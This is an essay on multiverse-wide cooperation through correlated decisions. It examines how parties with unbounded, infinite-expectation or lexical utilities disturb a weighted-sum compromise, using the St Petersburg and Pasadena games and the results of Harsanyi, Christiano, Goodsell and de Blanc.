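# Unbounded and infinite-valued utilities among parties to a multiverse compromise

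## The multiverse compromise and the kinds of utility its parties may have

A multiverse compromise is an arrangement in which agents who cannot interact each act partly for one another's values, because their decisions are correlated. The agents live too far apart in a large universe for any signal to pass between them, or in separate universes, if there are several. Oesterheld (2017) was the first to discuss the idea at length, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and concluded that all participants should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Later authors mostly call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

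The compromise adds up the parties' utilities, so those utilities must be numbers that can be added. But in some value systems value has no upper limit, and in others one good outranks any amount of another. The case for cooperating is much clearer than whether people with such values can join the compromise and how much everyone else would lose if they did.

### Correlated decisions

Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who coined the word "superrationality". Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while answering D gives the participant $5. A participant gets $5 more by answering D whatever the others do, so if all twenty reason that way, each gets $5. If all twenty answered C, each would get 19 × $2 = $38.

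Now suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of one participant, in identical circumstances, and that their minds work deterministically. Only two outcomes remain possible, all C or all D, and by answering C she learns that she is in the $38 world. She causes nothing in the other rooms. But her choice is evidence about theirs, and an evidential decision theorist picks the act whose expected result, given that she picks it, is best. Exact copies aren't essential either. If answering C raises by p the probability that each of the others answers C, it is worth 38p dollars to her against the $5 she gives up, so C is the better answer once p exceeds 5/38, about 13 per cent. (The threshold follows from the payoffs; Oesterheld does not compute it.)

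Correlations with strangers in other universes are presumably weak, but there may be a great many strangers. In Oesterheld's illustration, one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, so she can expect ten million more cooperators. If these influences are mostly independent of each other, a very large number of extra cooperators is close to certain, and she is not betting on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds: potential objections* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) adds that she would be making such a bet if the influences all held or all failed together, because she would then have a small chance of influencing everybody and a large chance of influencing nobody.

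In the multiverse, the payoffs are whatever the agents value rather than dollars. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and whose world has little suffering left. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who like art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an art lover faces the reverse choice in a world full of interesting things and miserable animals. If the two think alike, each has reason to help the other. Both must care about what happens in other universes, because otherwise neither could benefit the other.

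Oesterheld's derivation for the fully symmetric case assumes that the decisions of n agents are perfectly correlated and that each agent can produce either b units of utility for her own values or c units for each of k agents picked at random. If all help themselves, each gets b. If all help others, each of the n acts has probability k/n of benefiting a given agent, so she expects n × (k/n) × c = kc. Helping others is better whenever kc > b, and agents give their own values no priority.

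A causal decision theorist rejects the first step because she counts only what an act brings about, and so answers D even against her copies. Nguyen and Aldred grant that this view has a lot of support in the academic literature. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a different doubt, that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The compromise would then be a poor deal, because an agent's decision to work partly for those with different values would mostly be evidence that her own allies were doing the same, and hardly any evidence that those others were working for her. How to combine the parties' utilities therefore matters only if agents with different values are correlated enough to make the compromise worthwhile.

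### One weighted sum

A party is a value system together with the agents who hold it. Oesterheld assumes that each party has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which assigns real numbers to outcomes so that the party prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected number is higher. Such a function exists for any party whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions: the party can compare any two gambles; its preferences do not run in circles; mixing a third gamble equally into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it; and no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

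A party's preferences do not determine a unique utility function. If u represents them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so u and 100u describe the same preferences. But replacing u with 100u can change which outcome maximizes a sum of utilities. In Oesterheld's cake example, one eater values a piece of strawberry cake at 4 and a piece of vanilla at 1, and another values each at 1. When the two functions are added, a piece of vanilla adds 1 to the sum whichever eater gets it. If the first function is multiplied by 100, maximizing the sum gives all the vanilla to the first eater, although neither eater's tastes have changed. A weight, the positive number that multiplies a party's utility in the sum, has the same effect as a change of scale, so choosing weights is equivalent to choosing scales. How to choose them is contested, and some proposals use bargaining theory.

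The case for a sum, as against a product, say, or a rule that favours the worst-off party, rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Oesterheld uses it in the following form. Let the compromise rank gambles by a von Neumann-Morgenstern function of its own, the compromise function. And suppose that whenever every party expects at least as much from gamble P as from gamble Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. This condition is known as ex ante Pareto, because it compares what the parties expect before anyone knows how the gambles turn out. Then the compromise function is equivalent to

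λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the parties' utility functions and none of the weights λ is negative. Oesterheld thinks the condition cheap: an agent who adopts it commits herself only to not paying for a switch from P to Q when everyone likes P at least as much. The theorem leaves the weights open, and a function that puts all the weight on one party satisfies it. It also needs expectations to compare, and has no grip where a party's expected utility is undefined.

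Showing that agents in different universes should use the same weights takes a further argument. Oesterheld argues that bias wastes opportunities. Suppose two agents in symmetric positions each choose between 100 units of utility for herself and 105 for the other. If each counts the other's utility at nine tenths of her own, both keep the 100, although both could have had 105. (The figures are illustrative; Oesterheld uses x and x + ε.) He admits he has no formal proof that every biased compromise falls short in this way.

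Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, supplies one under certain conditions and illustrates the mechanism with an example. Alice has 10 units of a resource in her universe and Bob has 5 in his. Each unit spent on Alice's values, in either universe, is worth 1 to her. Spending x units on Bob's values in one universe is worth √(2x) to him, so his returns diminish within each universe. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. But Bob gains little from the last units he spends on himself in his own universe, and would gain much more from the first unit Alice spent on him in hers. If she spends one unit on his values and he spends two on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.86.

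Swaps of this kind run out only when the last unit spent on Bob does him as much good in one universe as in the other, which here means that both agents spend the same amount on him. Common weights bring that about. If both count Alice's utility once and Bob's twice, each spends 2 units on Bob, and the result is 11 for her and 4 for him. If Bob instead counts his own utility three times while Alice sticks to two, he spends 4.5 units on himself and she spends 2 on him, for totals of 8.5 and 5. The same 6.5 units, split evenly between the universes, would have given Bob 5.10 and cost Alice nothing. (The set-up is Treutlein's; the weights are illustrative.)

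An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Treutlein proves that if utilities add up across universes, as Alice's and Bob's do, and all agents use the same positive weights, the outcome is always Pareto-optimal. If the agents' weights differ by more than a common factor, and the boundary of what each agent can produce for the parties is smooth, the outcome is never Pareto-optimal. At a corner in the boundary, slightly different weights may select the same point, so the outcome can still be Pareto-optimal.

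Alice's and Bob's utilities are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of contributions from the individual universes, and no contribution depends on what happens in the other universes. Suppose there are two universes, and an agent in the first, which is otherwise empty, can create ten people with welfare 4. For a party that cares about total welfare, this adds 40 regardless of what happens in the second universe. For a party that cares about average welfare, the effect depends on the second universe. The new people raise the average from 2 to 3 if the second universe holds ten people at welfare 2, but lower it from 8 to 6 if it holds ten people at welfare 8. Treutlein's assumption of separability excludes the party that cares about average welfare, as well as any party for which some good has diminishing returns across the multiverse.

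Oesterheld thinks separability is natural where agents cannot affect one another causally. He shows that if every party's utility is a sum over universes, the compromise function is too, because its terms can be regrouped by universe. Each agent can then maximize her own universe's share without guessing what agents elsewhere are doing. His counterexample is a party that wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, to exist somewhere and places no value on a second. Whether an agent helps that party by working on a proof depends on whether someone else already has one.

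### Four kinds of party

The Riemann party has a *bounded* utility: 1 if a proof or disproof exists anywhere, 0 if none does, and nothing outside those limits.

By contrast, a party that values each happy life at one unit has *unbounded* utility. Every value is finite, but for any number, some possible outcome exceeds it. Whether the party's expected utility is also finite depends on the prospects it faces. Suppose an act will create N happy lives with probability 1/2ᴺ, for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected number of lives is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. As long as probability falls fast enough as outcomes get larger, an unbounded party has *finite expectations* and the weighted sum still makes sense.

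Now suppose the act creates 2ᴺ happy lives with probability 1/2ᴺ, for each positive integer N. Each possibility adds 1 to the expectation, and there are infinitely many of them, so the party has an *infinite expectation*. If the lives are instead happy for odd N and equally miserable for even N, the series is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the expectation is *undefined*. These differences come from the prospects, since the utility function is the same throughout.

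Unlike the other three, an *infinite-valued* or lexical party has a ranking that no real-valued utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern's sort can represent. Such a party might refuse to accept a single case of torture to spare any number of people a headache. It ranks a world with no suffering above a world with one headache, and that above a world with one case of torture. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's fourth condition, continuity, requires some gamble between the best and the worst of these worlds to be exactly as good as the middle one. No gamble meets this requirement, because with any chance of torture, however small, it is worse than the certain headache, and with no chance it is better. Oesterheld notes in a footnote that a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary, can represent such views. He leaves their full treatment outside the scope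 of his paper and suggests dropping everything below the top item, since under uncertainty the lower items usually won't affect the decision.

Caring about an infinite universe is different from having values without limit. Nguyen and Aldred describe someone who gains one dollar in a universe that contains infinitely many copies of her. By her values, the total gain is infinitely many dollars, and by standard cardinal arithmetic it would be no larger if she and every copy had gained two dollars. The total would still be infinite if she capped what any single universe is worth to her at a thousand dollars. Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, has a similar case in which someone gives $5,000 to save a life. If infinitely many people very like the donor face the same choice, the gift is strong evidence of infinitely many other gifts.

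The party that counts happy lives, by contrast, can have infinite expected utility from a single gamble in one universe, even though that universe will contain a finite number of people whatever the outcome. The Riemann party can care about infinitely many universes while its utility always stays within the range from 0 to 1.

### Finite agents, finite utilities

Oesterheld observes that most multiverse theories imply infinitely many agents. In a short appendix on infinite ethics, he says that his calculations nonetheless assume finitely many, each with a finite causal influence on her world. The derivation of kc > b depends on this assumption, because the n in n × (k/n) cancels only if n is finite. He expects a solution to infinite ethics to preserve most of the conclusions drawn from the finite case, though the appendix offers no argument for this. He is unsure whether correlated decisions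 make infinite ethics harder or are a step towards solving it.

Treutlein also assumes finitely many agents and finite utilities. He calls this a problem because a universe large enough for this sort of cooperation is most likely infinite. Like Oesterheld, he finds it plausible that solutions to infinite ethics would not overturn his conclusions. He is more concerned that there may be a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems. Perhaps a finite set could approximate them, but he acknowledges that the general case may raise new kinds of problems.

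His model requires utilities to be bounded, not just finite. In its basic form, each agent has finitely many actions, so every utility function has a largest and a smallest value. In the looser form that fits Alice and Bob, the attainable utilities must form a compact set, which also bounds them. The theorem about common weights therefore covers a party that counts happy lives only if there is a limit on how many lives the agents could create.

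## When a party's expected utility is infinite or undefined

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ᵏ dollars if that takes k tosses. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the puzzle to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. If the prizes are happy lives instead of dollars, the game gives a party that counts happy lives an expected utility of 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞. If that party joins a compromise, its infinite expected utility becomes a problem for the other parties too.

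### What happens to the other parties

Suppose a compromise has two members: the party that counts happy lives, with weight λ₁, and the Riemann party, with weight λ₂ and a utility of 1 or 0. One act starts a St Petersburg game in happy lives and leaves the Riemann hypothesis open. Its expected value for the compromise is

λ₁(1 + 1 + 1 + …) + λ₂ × 0 = ∞.

Another act starts the same game and also settles the hypothesis, for an expected value of

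λ₁(1 + 1 + 1 + …) + λ₂ × 1 = ∞.

The two acts tie. Raising λ₂ to a billion leaves them tied, as would any other finite weight. (This example is illustrative, as are those below that carry no author's name.)

A one-in-a-trillion chance of playing the game also has an infinite expectation, because a trillionth of an infinite sum is infinite. The compromise therefore ranks that chance equal to the certainty of playing, which the party that counts lives is unlikely to welcome. It also ranks that chance above any certain finite good, so it would give up both a certain proof and a billion certain happy lives to get it.

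An agent could break the original tie by dominance reasoning, because settling the hypothesis is better for one party and no worse for the other, however the coin lands. Dominance reasoning gives no answer when two acts start separate games with separate coins, because each act then turns out better for some results of the tosses and worse for others.

### Opposed values

Another party might count every life as one unit of loss. The game is worth ∞ to the life-counters and −∞ to this party, so the sum of their expected utilities, ∞ − ∞, is undefined. If one instead adds the two utilities before taking the expectation, they cancel at equal weights in every outcome, since 2ᵏ − 2ᵏ = 0, and the expected sum is 0. The order would make no difference if both expectations were finite. The utilities cancel only when the weights are exactly equal. If the life-counters' weight is 1.01 instead of 1,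 the expected sum is ∞, and if it is 0.99, the expected sum is −∞.

Parties with different concerns will rarely mirror each other so exactly. The Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004, is a better model of what they face. Someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. The expectation is

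1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which comes to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if one adds the terms in that order. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones, and a series like that can reach any total at all if one rearranges it. Taking one positive term and then two negative ones, over and over, gives about 0.35. Two positives for each negative give about 1.04. An expectation is supposed to depend on the payoffs and their probabilities, and neither tells us which order to use. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover argue that the game is even more troublesome for decision theory than St Petersburg, and reject Mark Colyvan's view that the question whether to play it is ill-posed.

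A compromise can face a Pasadena game even if none of its parties does. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss n, and an act then produces 2ⁿ/n units of happiness if n is odd or 2ⁿ/n units of suffering if n is even. A party that cares only about happiness has expected utility 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … = ∞, and a party that cares only about suffering has expected utility −(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …) = −∞. The first party clearly favors the act and the second clearly opposes it. A compromise function that weights the two equally has exactly the Pasadena payoffs, so its expectation depends on the order in which its terms are added.

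### The gambles that Harsanyi's theorem covers

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every party, and the compromise itself, has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. If every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, expected utilities are finite even when utility functions are unbounded. For example, a party can value a trillion lives at a trillion, and larger numbers of lives proportionally, without making the expected utility of any such gamble infinite. Treutlein's model has finitely many agents and bounded utilities, so expected utilities in it are always finite.

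*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not prove that an agent who meets their conditions will maximize expected utility over gambles with infinitely many outcomes. This has to be assumed separately, even if it seems natural.

The party that counts lives doesn't satisfy the hypothesis, because its preferences violate continuity. Continuity requires some chance of playing a St Petersburg game, with no lives otherwise, to be exactly as good as one happy life for certain. Suppose the chance is one in a million. Even if we ignore all prizes after the two-millionth toss, the game is worth two million lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of playing it is worth at least two lives, which is better than one for certain. The same argument works for any smaller chance if we count more tosses. So every positive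 chance is better than the sure life, and a zero chance is worse. The party that refused torture whatever was offered in return violated the same condition. Like that party, the life-counters have no von Neumann-Morgenstern function when infinite gambles are included, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how to weigh them.

### Gambles with no fair value

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that no infinite number, even of a more refined sort, can represent the game in the sum so that half a game is worth half as much as a whole one. Their character Lin values money linearly and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected value. She can compare any two gambles, and she prefers one to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

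If the game paid nothing after the nth toss, Lin would value it at n dollars. The full game is better than that for every n, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. But the game is certain to pay a finite sum, so if she has something worth more to her than every finite sum (true love is one of Russell and Isaacs's suggestions), keeping it is sure to turn out better than playing. Any proposed price is therefore too low or too high. This holds whatever kind of numbers we use for utilities, because a sure outcome with any proposed utility would be strictly better or strictly worse than the game. The game therefore has no utility for Lin that a compromise function could multiply by a weight.

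Lin's preferences also expose her to a sure loss. Suppose she holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game, A, and a stranger offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for another, B, which uses a different coin. The trip to make the swap costs $50. She goes, since she prefers B plus $50 to A. When she arrives, she learns that game B has already been played and its ticket pays $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but she values A above any finite sum, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the B ticket had paid.

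Russell and Isaacs trace the loss to Lin's violation of a principle about lists of events of which exactly one will happen, each with positive probability. If option P is at least as good as option Q given each event on such a list, then P is at least as good as Q overall, and it is strictly better overall if it is strictly better given at least one of the events. When the list is finite, this is equivalent to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a foundation of orthodox decision theory. Russell and Isaacs also allow infinite lists and call the result the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Lin prefers B given any result of the A coin and prefers A given any result of the B coin, so to satisfy the principle, she would have to strictly prefer each ticket to the other.

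Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for accepting the finite version also support the infinite one. People who violate either version can end up following a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another they could have chosen, and they will sometimes pay to avoid information. These arguments don't depend on how many answers a question has. They note that nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of the things that might be there.

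They then ask which transitive and complete preferences satisfy the condition. These are the preferences that one can represent by assigning each outcome a finite or infinite list of bounded real numbers and comparing the expectations item by item, starting with the first. Ordinary bounded utilities qualify, as lists with a single item. So do some rankings that put one good infinitely above another, which means that certain lexical parties satisfy the condition while the party counting happy lives does not.

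In its stricter form, ex ante Pareto also requires a compromise to prefer whatever one party prefers when all the others are indifferent. If Lin joins a compromise whose other members don't care how much money she has, the compromise must therefore favour the trip to Long Beach and, on the porch, keeping the ticket. Oesterheld considered ex ante Pareto an undemanding commitment, but when Lin is a party, it obliges an agent to pay for a trip that is certain to benefit no one.

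Russell and Isaacs are not fully persuaded by their own argument. They borrow a case about Methuselah, who says he prefers any nonzero chance of extra life to a dollar, as long as the number of extra years is large enough for that chance. These preferences seem fine to Russell and Isaacs, but are enough to construct a St Petersburg game in years of life. They conclude that it is "entirely reasonable" to treat the infinite principles with suspicion.

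### Gambles better than themselves

Someone might blame Lin's trouble on the assumption that she can compare everything, or on the idea that preferences should fit together over time. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano derives a contradiction without either, and without assuming transitivity or a utility function. He uses three premises:

- Antisymmetry: no two gambles are each better than the other.
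- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, measured from some baseline.
- Dominance: if one replaces every component of a gamble by something better and keeps the probabilities, the result is a better gamble.

For the party that counts lives, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on is such a sequence. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of no lives, 1/4 of one life, 1/8 of three, 1/16 of nine, and so on. Replace "no lives" by a coin flip between none and one, "one life" by a flip between none and three, "three lives" by a flip between none and nine, and continue in the same way. Each replacement is an improvement, since half of three is more than one, and half of nine is more than three. By dominance, the whole gamble has improved. But the new gamble gives a 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 chance of no lives, a 1/4 chance of one, a 1/8 chance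 of three, and so on, so it is the gamble we started with. It is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids. (The argument is Christiano's; the numbers of lives are illustrative.)

A second result uses a weaker dominance principle but assumes more about the values. It assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, so that there is a sequence of alternately good and bad outcomes in which a half chance of each outcome outweighs the certainty of the previous one. For example, suppose an act produces one happy life with probability 1/2, three miserable ones with probability 1/4, nine happy ones with probability 1/8, twenty-seven miserable ones with probability 1/16, and so on, where each miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good. If we pair the possibilities in order, starting with the one happy life and the three miserable ones, each pair is a gamble worse than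 nothing (the first contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4). If we instead set the single happy life aside and pair the three miserable lives with the nine happy ones, the twenty-seven miserable with the next eighty-one happy, and so on, then each pair is better than nothing, and so is the single happy life. The result requires only the dominance principle that a mixture of gambles all better than some fixed outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. By that principle, the act is both better and worse than doing nothing.

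Christiano considers allowing values to be unbounded in only one direction, which blocks this second argument, though he finds the asymmetry unappealing. This restriction may not help a compromise. If one party cares only about happiness and another only about suffering, each has values that are unbounded in a single direction, so the second contradiction doesn't arise for either party alone. It does arise for the compromise, because the weighted sum of their values is unbounded in both directions. The compromise then violates Harsanyi's premise that it can rank gambles coherently, and no choice of weights fixes this. It doesn't violate his other premise, ex ante Pareto, which doesn't apply here because the two parties disagree about the act.

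The easiest response is to give up unbounded utilities, but Christiano points out that this is a claim about what someone's preferences are, and those preferences may be unbounded. If all infinitely good prospects were instead treated as incomparable, nobody choosing between them would have a reason to prefer an extra dollar in every outcome, or a doubled probability of all the good ones. Extended number systems don't help, because the proofs never use numbers. Christiano thinks the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utilities may be to stop describing uncertainty by probabilities and find another way to represent preferences over uncertain situations.

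A milder suggestion is to keep probabilities and allow each decision only finitely many possible outcomes. Christiano doubts that unbounded utilities would then mean much. If a person might face infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, then their parents' decision about how to raise them has infinitely many outcomes, because it affects how they will act in all of those decisions. *Utility need not be bounded*, by contrast, disputes that bounded utility follows from the various systems of axioms. It borrows a maxim from the physicist E. T. Jaynes that when an infinity causes trouble, looking at the limiting process that produced it will usually resolve the problem. That would suit a compromise if its infinite gambles were always limits of finite ones in a single natural order, but the Pasadena game is a problem because it has several such orders.

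### Ann, Bob and the sum

The conflict with ex ante Pareto itself is sharpest in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020), which describes two prospects that affect only the welfare of two people, Ann and Bob. In the first, here called Together, Ann and Bob always get equal amounts. In the second, here called Apart, one of them gets 2 and the other gets more.

| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | … |
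|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together: Ann | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | … |
| Together: Bob | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | … |
| Together: total | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | … |
| Apart: Ann | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | … |
| Apart: Bob | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | … |
| Apart: total | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 18 | … |

Under Together, Ann has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Her chances under Apart are the same, because the probabilities of the columns in which she gets 2 add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. Bob's chances are also the same under both prospects. So neither has reason to prefer one prospect to the other, and ex ante Pareto implies that the two prospects are equally good. But the total under Apart is larger by 2 in every column.

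If Ann and Bob are parties with equal weights, the compromise function is that total. The total is higher under Apart whatever happens, but ex ante Pareto requires indifference. Harsanyi used ex ante Pareto to derive the weighted sum, yet the two conflict on these prospects. Unequal weights don't remove the conflict. If Bob's weight is twice Ann's, halving all his stakes gives the same table of weighted utilities. Goodsell mentions that we could avoid the conflict if we either stopped measuring the overall value of an outcome by the total or denied that lives can be good or bad without limit. A compromise that took the first option would no longer maximize a weighted sum.

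Goodsell's main theorem concerns a broader principle, Anteriority, on which two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing under both, and the same chances of each level of welfare if they do exist. Goodsell shows that, given some modest premises, this contradicts the principle that a prospect with better chances of good outcomes is better. Goodsell assumes that there are infinitely many possible people, that any finite group of them could exist at any levels of welfare, and that any outcomes can be combined with any probabilities. The other premises are that it doesn't matter which of two equally well-off people exists, that "equally good" is transitive, and that in at least one case, adding two people at some level of welfare makes the world better or worse.

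A choice facing an agent on Jupiter shows the conflict. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. An agent on Saturn has rigged the blue button to create 2ⁿ Saturnians, and the Jovian agent must rig one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ Jovians. If she rigs red, 2ⁿ people will exist whichever button God presses. If she rigs blue, twice that number will exist if God presses blue, and nobody will if God presses red. Rigging red therefore gives a 1/2 chance of two people, 1/4 of four, 1/8 of eight and so on, while rigging blue gives the same chances except for a 1/2 chance of nobody instead of two people. If the lives are good, rigging red is better. Yet each possible Jovian has the same chance of existing either way, and the choice makes no difference to the Saturnians.

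So what the Jovian should do depends on what the Saturnian has done, although the planets do not interact. Oesterheld's regrouping of the sum by universe was supposed to spare agents from having to consider what happens in places they cannot affect. Goodsell's case needs one coin and one pair of buttons for both planets, and separate universes presumably share nothing like that. But agents in different universes may be uncertain about the same thing, such as a law of nature that holds everywhere, and this shared uncertainty could serve the same function as the coin.

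### How often the problem arises

A party with unbounded utilities may have undefined expected utilities even if it is never offered a St Petersburg game. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable rule that fits its observations so far, as do theoretical ideal learners such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI. The probabilities needn't be computable, but each must be at least as large as some positive number that one can compute from the rule's description. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge exactly when the function is bounded. If the function is unbounded, the expected utility of every untried action is undefined.

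The proof relies on short programs being able to produce very large numbers. As the maximum program length increases, the largest output infinitely often exceeds any quantity one can compute from that length. De Blanc builds a sequence of hypotheses, all consistent with the data, whose utilities grow in this way. The lower limits on their probabilities are computable, so they cannot shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, so the series cannot converge.

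In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If utility has no upper limit (in a sense that covers all computable utility functions), the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or +∞. If it has no lower limit, the expected utility is either undefined or −∞. De Blanc's own reservation is that utility is defined only over what the agent perceives, as if people cared about their perceptions of their families and friends rather than the families and friends themselves. The parties to a multiverse compromise care about universes that nobody here will ever perceive, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Its mechanism seems more general, though, because it requires only that some easily described stakes are so vast that their low probability doesn't offset their size.

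An agent can avoid infinite or undefined expected utility by assigning some hypotheses zero probability. *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* records an attempt to refute de Blanc's theorem this way, and the reply that it violates the theorem's conditions, which require a positive probability for every computable hypothesis that fits the data. One could also make probabilities fall at least as fast as stakes rise. This would be strange in a compromise, because different parties have different stakes, and a prior designed to keep one party's expected utility finite may not keep another's finite.

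### Comparing differences

Most decisions require only a comparison between options, not a value for each. Colyvan, who had earlier recommended dominance reasoning for the Pasadena game, developed this idea in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). To compare two acts, an agent subtracts the utility of one from that of the other in each possible state of the world, then takes the expectation of the differences. The acts that tied at the start, with and without a proof, differ by λ₂ in every state, so the expected difference is λ₂ and the Riemann party's interests count again. The same rule would let an agent ignore a St Petersburg game in a distant universe, provided the game goes the same way whatever she does.

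It also helps with Ann and Bob's case. If we take the columns of their table in pairs, Ann gets 2 under Together in the first pair and either 4 or 2 under Apart, which averages 3. In every later pair she also does better by 1 on average under Apart, and so does Bob. If both compared the prospects like this, both would prefer Apart, and ex ante Pareto would rank it higher, as the sum does. But Ann would then have to prefer Apart even though it gives her exactly the same chance of every outcome as Together. And if we take the columns singly, her probability-weighted differences are 1/2, 0, 1/2, −1/4, 1/2, −3/8 and so on, and their sum doesn't converge. Comparing prospects this way doesn't help Lin either, because the difference between two games on separate coins has no expectation.

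Kenny Easwaran looks at repeated play. According to Alexander's *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011), he distinguishes a strong expectation, which the Pasadena game lacks, from a weak one, which it has. If someone plays many times, their average winnings are very likely to be close to the weak expectation, here about 0.69, though over an endless run the average will keep moving far away from it. Alexander objects that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. That objection is weaker in a multiverse, where a billion correlated agents who choose to play may be playing a billion times. But their coins must be independent, and the agents may share the uncertainties that matter most. The method also isn't general. *Making Do Without Expectations* proves that some games like Pasadena have no weak expectation either, and proposes a theory of relative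 utilities instead.

Comparing differences seems the more promising reply, but it requires each state to have the same probability whichever act one chooses. A causal decision theorist can meet this requirement by taking as states only things she cannot affect, and what happens in distant universes then cancels. An evidential reasoner cannot rely on this cancellation, because her choice is evidence about how distant agents behave, and without that evidence she would have no reason to join the compromise.

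Suppose a single distant agent will start one of two St Petersburg games, each with its own coin. If she cooperates, the prizes are happy lives, and if she doesn't, they are works of art, which another party values without limit. If our agent cooperates, the probability that the distant agent does too is 51 per cent rather than 50. A causal decision theorist can ignore the distant game because her choice doesn't affect it. For an evidential decision theorist, the expected difference between cooperating and not cooperating includes 0.01 × ∞ for the lives gained and −0.01 × ∞ for the art lost, so even this small correlation makes it undefined. If both games used the same coin, every outcome would give as many lives in one game as works of art in the other, and at equal weights the difference would be zero.

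She could instead treat her choice as the choice of everyone correlated with her, and let a state specify how many of them there are and what their acts would achieve. The probabilities of states then no longer depend on what she does, at least if the correlation is perfect, so she can again subtract the utilities of two acts state by state. But the difference in each state is now the effect of one agent's cooperation multiplied by the size of the class. Suppose the class has 2ᵏ members with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and cooperation gains one unit per member in every state. The expected difference is then infinite, which still clearly favors cooperating.

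If cooperation helps in some states and does harm in others, expected utility may not determine whether to cooperate. Cooperation might do harm in states where the correlated agents are mostly allies, as DiGiovanni worries they may be. Suppose it gains one unit per member when k is odd and loses one when k is even. An agent who counts only her own contribution gets 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − … = 1/3, so she cooperates. If she counts the whole class, she gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum.

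The method works for correlated choices when the number of correlated agents, multiplied by what each can gain or lose, has a finite expectation. If the universe contains infinitely many such agents, that expectation isn't finite, even for parties with bounded stakes in each universe. If the number is certainly finite but unknown, an agent who gives every computable hypothesis some probability will presumably find, much as in de Blanc's proof, that under some hypotheses the number grows by a far larger factor than the probability shrinks.

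## Adding up value over infinitely many universes

A party can cap what any one universe is worth to it and still have an infinite total. Suppose it scores every universe from 0 to 1, according to how well the people there live, and adds up the scores. If infinitely many universes score at least 1/100, the total is infinite. It is finite only if almost all universes score very close to zero. If the scale runs from −1 to 1 instead, and infinitely many other universes score −1/100 or less, the total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Infinite lotteries caused the same problem for parties with unbounded local values, but here it can arise with bounded local values and no uncertainty.

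### Paralysis and class action

Suppose the world already contains infinitely much good and infinitely much bad, and a person can add only a finite amount of either. In standard cardinal arithmetic ∞ + 10 = ∞, so neither saving ten lives nor killing ten people changes the total amount of good or bad. If acts matter only through these totals, everything anyone can do is equally good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made this argument in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), calls the problem infinitarian paralysis. A compromise between parties with infinite totals has the same problem, whatever positive weights they use.

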